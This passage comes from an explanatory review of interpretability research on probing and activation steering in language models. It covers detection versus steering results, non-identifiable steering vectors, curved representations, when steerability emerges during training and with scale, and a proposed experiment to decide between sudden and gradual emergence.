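They also compared whole representations, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Pairs of trained models averaged 0.612, while pairs of randomly initialised models averaged 0.864. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing, or that either has learned anything.

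### Good detectors that steer badly

In a larger comparison, *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to pick out texts that contained the concept. For steering, another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

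| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. In the two sparse autoencoder rows, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse when Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected each concept.

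One likely reason why a probe steers worse than a difference of means is that the probe's job is to separate two groups, and the best way to do that is to rely on whatever varies least within each group. Suppose a concept changes two independent components of the activation by 2 and 0.5 on average, and their variances within each group are 4 and 0.05. The best linear probe weights each component by its difference divided by its variance:

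probe weights = (2/4, 0.5/0.05) = (0.5, 10)

The probe points almost entirely along the second component, but the concept changes the first component four times as much as the second. Adding the probe's direction to an activation therefore changes it quite differently from the way the concept does.

Wu and colleagues also found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any kind of steering. That matters for controlling a model, but a prompt affects every layer at once, so it can't show which internal variable changed the response. The sparse autoencoders may also deserve a better score than they got because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the automatic labels for their features tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

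Smaller studies have found concepts that researchers can read but not steer. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along several probe directions changed behaviour as predicted, but steering along the direction for the audience's expertise did not. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no relation between a probe's confidence on a question and how much steering helped (r = −0.002). It estimates that 88% of the signal behind its steering direction was shared with computation that the task needs. Probes can still be useful in such cases, and the study used their outputs to decide when a model should decline to answer.

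Steering can fail even when a model uses the concept, because the model may use it at a different layer, along a different direction, or in a form that adding a single vector can't reproduce.

### What a successful intervention supports

If adding v changes behaviour in the intended way, and other vectors of the same length don't, then the direction of v affects behaviour. It is also a lever in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, a high-level variable that people can use without adjusting individual weights. But the model may not normally use that direction.

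The two-number example shows why if true statements instead have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). The steering vector is then (2, 2), and adding α times this vector raises the score by 6α. All of that increase comes from the first number. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, −50) would raise the score by the same amount, so the model's answers could not show which of the three lies along the direction that the model reads.

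Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for real models. For small pushes, the change in the output is approximately:

change in output scores ≈ αJv

The matrix J measures how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect on those scores (Jv₀ = 0), then v + v₀ steers exactly as well as the steering vector v. The researchers tested this in a Llama and a Qwen model by adding random vectors at right angles to v, for five traits such as formality and sentiment. The effect on the rated trait differed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they consider negligible.

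The argument is sound for small pushes, but the experiment would also find no difference if v barely changed the output. That could explain why two sentiment vectors from different methods had similar effects despite pointing more than 120 degrees apart. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may do something on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), provides better support. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly, so at most one could have matched the direction the model uses.

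Steering can also change a model's answer without changing the information the model computes it from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares several interventions that all change behaviour but support different conclusions, including adding a fixed direction and replacing a stored value with another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country that contains Lyon, and steering changes the answer to "Madrid". The vector may have replaced France with Spain in the model's computation, or only made the word "Madrid" more likely. Researchers can test this by applying the same vector to a question about the country's main language. The vector probably changed the country if the answer becomes "Spanish", and probably didn't if the answer is "Madrid" or still "French".

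The label on a feature may be wrong even when steering works. A language model usually labels sparse autoencoder features based on texts on which they are active, without taking into account their effect on the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) therefore defines a component as representing a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction.

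They applied this to features from open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced basic steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

Their target was Anthropic's research on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. In one experiment, researchers set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so some of the fragility they found may be specific to Llama or to the open autoencoders. But a feature at five times its maximum is far outside anything the model normally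 encounters, so the experiment shows that the feature can affect an answer, not that it usually does.

Steerable directions are not limited to the small open models used in most of these studies. More recent work found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, and showed that they causally affect its behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) cites this as evidence that steering along linear directions works in frontier models.

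### Ruling out other explanations

Any sufficiently large change to an activation will change the output, so researchers need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A random vector contains almost none of the steering vector, so adding one shows the effect of disturbance alone.

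The same control applies when researchers remove directions instead of adding them. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined vectors that change how models describe their own attitude to risk. Removing twelve chosen directions from the activations eliminated the vectors' effect, while removing equally many random directions preserved 99% of it. But this control isn't enough by itself, because removing the chosen directions changed the models' self-descriptions even without steering, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer at all. The vectors that changed self-descriptions also differed from those that changed the models' risky choices, although a label such as "risk-taking" would fit both.

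Researchers also need to measure side effects. In every method that Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction. If steering makes a model mention a concept in every sentence without answering the question, its behaviour has changed, but researchers learn little about how it normally uses the concept. In the medical study, erasing the concept reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

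Researchers usually try many steering strengths and keep the best, which will look good partly by luck. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, so they used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol, in which researchers select the layer on validation data, choose the strength that changes behaviour most within fixed limits on lost capability, and freeze both before testing on new prompts.

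### Predicting where steering works

Billa looked for a measurement that predicts whether steering will succeed. A language model's last step converts its final activation into a score for every token. Billa applied that step to the activations of earlier layers and measured how often the correct answer scored highest. This share is the concept's linear accessibility at that layer. The measurement requires no training, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can.

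The test covered 24 families of concepts with two possible answers each, in five models from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer more for concepts with higher peak accessibility, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Continents, for example, had a peak accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Most concepts related to odd and even numbers had a peak below 0.05, and steering them had almost no effect.

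Billa also trained an ordinary probe on Gemma-2-2B. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In five broader families of questions, including arithmetic and geography, accessibility was zero for the first 16 of the model's 26 layers, although a nonlinear probe could recover many of the answers much earlier. A researcher who relied on probes would conclude that the concepts were ready for use long before difference-of-means steering could affect the answer.

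Billa acknowledges that the correlations partly reflect concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed above 0.8 in three other models. The two measurements are also closely related by design, because accessibility tests whether an activation already points towards the answer's token, and the steering test measures the probability of that same token. The result is good evidence about which vectors can make the model output a given word, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept in earlier steps of its reasoning.

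Billa's finding that the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B was useless for steering factual answers may not apply to other kinds of steering. Wu and colleagues asked an instruction-trained version of the same model for longer responses, and difference-of-means steering worked better at layer 10 than at layer 20. When steering adds a topic to an essay, later layers can build on the change, but replacing a one-word answer may require steering close to the output.

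Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a predictor that doesn't involve output tokens. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the variation within the two groups of examples:

separation = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

They measured steerability as the slope of a line relating the model's preference for the target answer to steering strength. Across six models and 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions, the correlation between separation and steerability was 0.76. A longer v could increase both the separation score and the slope, but length probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. The average cosine between v and the difference within each pair of examples, which ignores the length of v, also correlated with steerability, at 0.63 to 0.82.

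Bhattarai and Alhanai then created artificial data in which they knew the concept's true direction. Separation had a correlation of 0.91 with how close v was to that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because researchers have a poor estimate of the direction, not because the model lacks one. They stress that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor could explain it.

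Braun had found similar patterns in Llama 2-7B-Chat, where steering was more reliable when the training pairs differed in similar directions. For example, two pairs might have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), and projecting onto it separates both pairs correctly. But the cosine between this average and either difference is only 0.32, so the average captures little of what distinguishes the examples in either pair. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction closely approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

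### Concepts that lie on curves

For some concepts, steering can fail because it assumes a single straight direction. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle with a radius of 1. A linear probe could distinguish the days perfectly. But adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday gives a point outside the circle, on the side towards Wednesday, because "one day later" points in a different direction at each place on the circle. A researcher who tested this vector on every day might conclude that the model doesn't use the order of the days, even though the circle represents that order.

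Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays and one for months, and open curves for letters and ages. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

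The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. This happens because the middle of the line is far from every day. On a circle of radius 1, the halfway point between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each day. Averaged over the four concepts, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer than those along the straight line to what the model produces without intervention.

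That result partly follows from the method, because points on the curve resemble natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also worked backwards, starting with a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The model's outputs therefore seem to depend on the shape of the representation, at least for these simple ordered concepts.

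Steering in a straight line still produces the right answer if it ends exactly at the target. But judging a representation by steering only partway, or by applying a single vector everywhere, can be misleading.

### When a structure counts as formed

A probe and an intervention can give different dates for the same structure, so the dispute about emergence partly depends on which one researchers use. Suppose a feature has strength *r* in the activations, and later layers respond to it with sensitivity *w*. Its contribution to the output is r × w. A probe depends only on *r*. Steering with a vector of fixed length depends only on *w*, because the researcher supplies the feature. Removing the feature from ordinary runs depends on both:

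| Situation | *r* | *w* | Readable by a probe | Effect of adding 1 unit | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present but unused | 0.8 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Usable but absent | 0 | 0.8 | No | 0.8 | 0 |
| Partly working | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fully working | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

A structure should count as formed when the model uses it, which is true only in the last two rows. In the first row, researchers have found a possible part of a mechanism. In the second, steering alone would be misleading, because the model responds to a feature it doesn't yet produce. The best evidence therefore combines steering with removing the feature on ordinary inputs. This requirement is weaker than screening off, since the model can use a structure without the rest of the network being irrelevant.

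By this standard, the truth curve for Pythia-6.9B shows only that truth gradually became easier to read. The model could have started using it much later, or all at once. The jump that Sawmya and colleagues found between 160 and 410 million parameters also concerns which features are active, not what they do. The evidence for the modular addition circuit is stronger. For thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, removing the circuit's frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, so the model was already using the circuit while it was still forming.

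A causal test can also make a structure that grows gradually seem to form late. The effect of removal is the product of *r* and *w*, like the strength of the two-layer linear network described earlier, so it stays small until both are fairly large. The structure has therefore formed by the time an intervention first works, but weaker versions may have had a small effect before then.

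## When steerability appears and whether it grows with size

Most steering experiments use finished models, so they can't show when during training a concept became steerable. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints from across a training run. Their main model was Crystal, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its checkpoints were 15,000 steps apart.

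### Steering a model as it trains

A raw checkpoint can't hold a conversation. In one example, a prompt telling the model that it was stupid and disliked produced an announcement of a new album by a New Zealand band. She and colleagues therefore trained every checkpoint briefly on the same set of dialogues before testing it.

They call their method the Intervention Detector. For anger, it works as follows:

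1. ChatGPT writes short scenarios that would make someone angry, such as a person cutting in line without apologising, and others that suggest a different emotion.
2. The checkpoint reads the scenarios in pairs, one angry and one not. The researchers subtract one activation from the other at the last token, which gives 256 differences.
3. Principal component analysis finds *v*, the direction that accounts for the most variation in those differences.
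4. For a new scenario with activation *h*, the detector's score is h·v.

This score only measures the activations, as a probe does. To test steering, She and colleagues added 40 times *v* at each of the top ten of the model's 32 layers, then asked ChatGPT to rate the anger in the response. They gave ChatGPT a steered response from the fully fine-tuned model as the standard for 10 out of 10.

Until 48% of the way through training, the scores for anger looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, they were above 0.8 in the higher layers. Steering had no notable effect until about the 68% point, when it rose sharply. The model could express anger before then when prompted to.

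She and colleagues suggest that a model may represent anger before the representation is linearly separable, and that steering requires this separability. The model may instead have already had a usable direction for anger, which a prompt could activate but the method failed to find. Removing candidate anger directions while the model responds to a prompt could help distinguish these explanations. If this eliminated prompted anger at a checkpoint where steering still failed, the model was probably already using one of those directions.

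### Why anger came before sadness

Anger and fear became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust responded to steering later and more weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The emotions that became steerable earlier also formed more distinct clusters in the activations. That fits the separability explanation, but it doesn't explain why anger separates sooner than sadness.

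Part of the difference may come from using one steering strength for every emotion. In sample responses that She and colleagues give from the finished model, steering seven layers at a strength of 40 produced obvious anger but no sadness, which appeared at eleven layers. The standard setting of ten layers was therefore well above what anger needed but may have been barely enough for sadness. If so, a somewhat weaker sadness direction at an earlier checkpoint would have had no visible effect. The sample responses also appear to answer an insult, which is more likely to provoke anger than surprise or disgust. These are single examples, but they give a reason to find the right strength for each emotion before comparing when the emotions become steerable.

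### A step or a slope

The curve for anger looks like a step, but the width test from earlier sections can't confirm this because any change that starts so late will count as sudden. A change that starts at 68% of training and finishes by the end spans at most log₁₀(100/68), or 0.17 powers of ten.

The extraction method could also create a step. Suppose the differences between paired activations vary along two unrelated directions, one for anger and one for the length of the scenario. The variance due to length stays at 5, while the variance due to anger grows steadily:

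| Variance due to anger | Direction that the method returns | Effect of steering on anger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Length | None |
| 4.0 | Length | None |
| 4.9 | Length | None |
| 5.1 | Anger | Full |
| 6.0 | Anger | Full |

Anger grows by only 4% between the third and fourth rows, but the steering vector changes completely. She and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this. Around the time an emotion became steerable, its vector changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next. Early in training, the leading component also explained about as much variation as the components after it, and its share then grew.

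Averaging the differences would avoid this kind of switch, because the average contains some of the anger direction from the start. She and colleagues report that average-based vectors can give similar maps of detector scores, which counts against the switch as a full explanation. They did not compare how well the two kinds of vector steer, leaving that for future work.

Their other measurements look more gradual. They built vectors from right and wrong answers to four sets of questions on science, common sense and reading. Adding these vectors lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, by progressively larger amounts. On two of the four sets, the benefit appeared only at the final checkpoint. A gradual cause can produce this change from harm to benefit. For example, if noise in a vector lowers accuracy by two percentage points and its useful part adds a benefit that grows smoothly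 from zero to four points, the net effect becomes positive halfway through that growth.

She and colleagues treat steerability as separate from reasoning ability, but the timing leaves some doubt about whether it is. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the fine-tuned checkpoints improved from 40.5% to 43.9% between 7% and 70% of training, then reached 49.4% by the end. The largest gain from one checkpoint to the next was 2.9 points, between 70% and 78% of training, just after anger became steerable. One gain of that size could be noise, but a broader change in the model might have improved both steerability and reasoning.

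She and her colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when steerability begins, because emotions have no right answer and the ratings depend on a judge's interpretation. Their results also come from single training runs. They repeated some measurements with different random seeds but didn't retrain Crystal from scratch. Amber, a second open model of about the same size, showed a similar pattern in its detector scores.

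The results are good evidence that one way of steering anger started to work late and fairly abruptly. They are weaker evidence that the model's representation of anger formed abruptly, because the steering vector may have improved faster than the representation did. The experiments also covered only one model size, so they can't show whether the same concept becomes steerable earlier in a larger model.

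### Are larger models easier to steer?

Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues compared models across hundreds of concepts and concluded that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted by UC San Diego. They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) is a follow-up that shares an author with the earlier research and uses the same 512 concepts and scoring. The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. To find the vector for a fear of marriage, for example, researchers take 400 general statements and ask the model what it thinks of each. For half the statements, they first tell it to play someone who is afraid of marriage. An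 algorithm then learns a vector that distinguishes the two halves. A model's score is the percentage of concepts it can be steered towards, meaning that its responses reflect the concept.

This percentage depends heavily on how researchers extract the vector. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, and the earlier method always took its activations from the one that closes the label for the model's turn. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried others in Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model or the learning algorithm:

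| Concept class | Token that closes the label | Token that opens the label | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Loved places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

In the last column, the researchers chose the token with the most attention to the role-playing instruction, separately at each layer. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with that token's attention to the instruction in each prompt. With their full method, about 95% of concepts became steerable.

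An 8-billion-parameter model therefore went from being steerable on about half of the concepts to nearly all of them, without any change to its parameters. A researcher who had used only the first method would have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears. If the first method suited a larger model better, that model would have seemed more steerable even if both models had equally good directions. A score of 95% on the benchmark also leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

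The best layers to steer also differ between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers were generally the most responsive to the role instruction, and steering all the layers worked best. In Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Qwen models, a smaller subset of layers seemed to matter most. Any fixed rule about where to steer could therefore favour one model size.

"Newer and larger" also combines two explanations. Even the two Llama models in the follow-up differ in version (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size. A newer model may be more steerable because of better data or more instruction training, while a larger one may be better at playing roles. If it writes a more convincing person with a fear of marriage, a judge will recognise the concept more often, even when the vector has had no more influence on its activations. Researchers could check for this by prompting each model to play the same roles and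 comparing its steered responses with its prompted ones.

Other tests suggest the opposite, that larger models are harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal experiment on a web forum, tried to make models answer factual questions wrongly while keeping them able to solve simple coding problems. Smaller models were much easier to steer, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Both results could be right, because making a model play a role is a different task from making it assert something false. A larger model might have a clearer direction for a persona and also more ways to recover a familiar fact.

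### A large model that returns to the question

The effect of a steering vector also may not last. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate probability, while steering them towards unrelated sparse autoencoder features. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the researchers were still adding the vector at every token.

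A judge model divided each response into attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started over and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of its steered responses. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses explicitly started over.

The model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart its answer, because reading irrelevant text in its own response can be enough. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison.

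The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 successful corrections, the researchers measured how relevant the steered model's text was. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after a relevant passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 when it followed a restart naturally. Relevant context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, from some internal mechanism that resists the vector, or from both.

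There is some causal evidence that internal features contribute to self-correction. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, which leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Removing comparable random features didn't reduce the rate.

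These results show that a vector can work at first and then lose its influence, which complicates the claim that bigger models are more steerable. In the probability example, steering succeeds if researchers judge only the first sentence but mostly fails if they judge the final answer. A larger model could respond more strongly to a vector and also recover from it more often.

However, the effect is small, since counting every explicit correction as a steering failure would lower a success rate by about four percentage points. The true effect could be larger, because the judge did not count models that returned to the question without saying so. The experiment also can't show which model is hardest to push off topic in the first place, because McKenzie and colleagues deliberately made this difficulty similar for every model. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first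 attempts scored about 30 on average.

They caution that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The only model that often passed 1% was also the only one from the Llama 3.3 release. They also steered it at layer 33 of 80, but steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, so the larger model had 47 layers left to counteract the vector, compared with 13 for the smaller one. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay from the company behind the research, calls the relationship with size preliminary because too few models were tested.

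McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which steering became less effective in larger models. That study avoids mixing model families by using Llama 2 models, but a weaker response to one steering method could still mean that the method suits larger models less well.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use one family of models that differ only in size, trained on the same text in the same order. The family could have twelve models ranging from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, each about 1.5 times as large as the one before. Training all twelve would take roughly three times as much computation as training the largest alone. Using five random seeds for each size would raise the total to about 15 times the computation of the largest run.

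The extra seeds are worth running because they would usually let researchers see when an outcome was partly luck. If a structure forms in half of the runs at some size, five runs will all agree only about 6% of the time. Researchers would also need frequent checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints for every tenfold increase in training steps, about six would fall within a change as narrow as the formation of induction heads.

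At every checkpoint, researchers would measure the same concepts in several ways:

- *Reading:* how far apart a newly trained probe places examples with and without the concept, compared with the same probe on an untrained network.
- *Steering:* how much a small push changes behaviour, compared with random vectors of the same length. The push should be the same fraction of a typical activation in every model.
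- *Removal:* how much behaviour changes on ordinary inputs when researchers remove the concept.
- *Prompting:* whether the model can show the behaviour when a prompt asks for it.

Researchers should choose the concepts in advance, and estimate each direction by more than one method and with different numbers of examples. If a model appears to become steerable only when they switch methods, the change comes from the measurement. Testing concepts that affect the next word, such as singular and plural, would avoid the need to fine-tune every checkpoint. For longer responses, they should score the beginning and the end separately, to catch models that return to their usual behavior partway through.

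The sudden and gradual views make different predictions:

| Measurement | Sudden emergence | Gradual coalescence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading below the apparent threshold | No signal, even with many more examples | A weak signal that more examples reveal |
| Steering and removal below it | No more effect than random directions | Small effects that grow |
| Models just above and below it | A working structure or none | The same structure at different strengths |
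| Separate seeds | Each run jumps, perhaps at different steps | Each run passes through intermediate strengths |

The most informative result might be a mixed one, in which reading improves smoothly with size but steering begins to work abruptly. That would mean the concept coalesced gradually, while the later layers' ability to use it emerged suddenly. Removing the feature couldn't show this on its own, because the effect of removal can rise steeply even when the feature and the later layers' sensitivity to it both grow gradually. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the removal curve is sharper than the reading and steering curves together predict.

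The view that emergence means a new level of description doesn't imply anything about how steep these curves are. Its defenders would also need to measure how well a few high-level variables predict the model's behaviour compared with its full activations. For example, in the prompts where a model chooses "an" because it plans to say "accountant", different activations that carry the same plan should lead to the same article if the planned word captures everything relevant to that choice. The gap in accuracy between the two predictions could close slowly or suddenly. If it stayed large while steering worked well, the concept would be useful for controlling the model but would not adequately describe it.

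Researchers could try a smaller version without training new models, because the PolyPythias models already cover several sizes and seeds. Grammatical number would be a sensible first concept, since Ge and colleagues have traced the features behind verb agreement in Pythia-160M.
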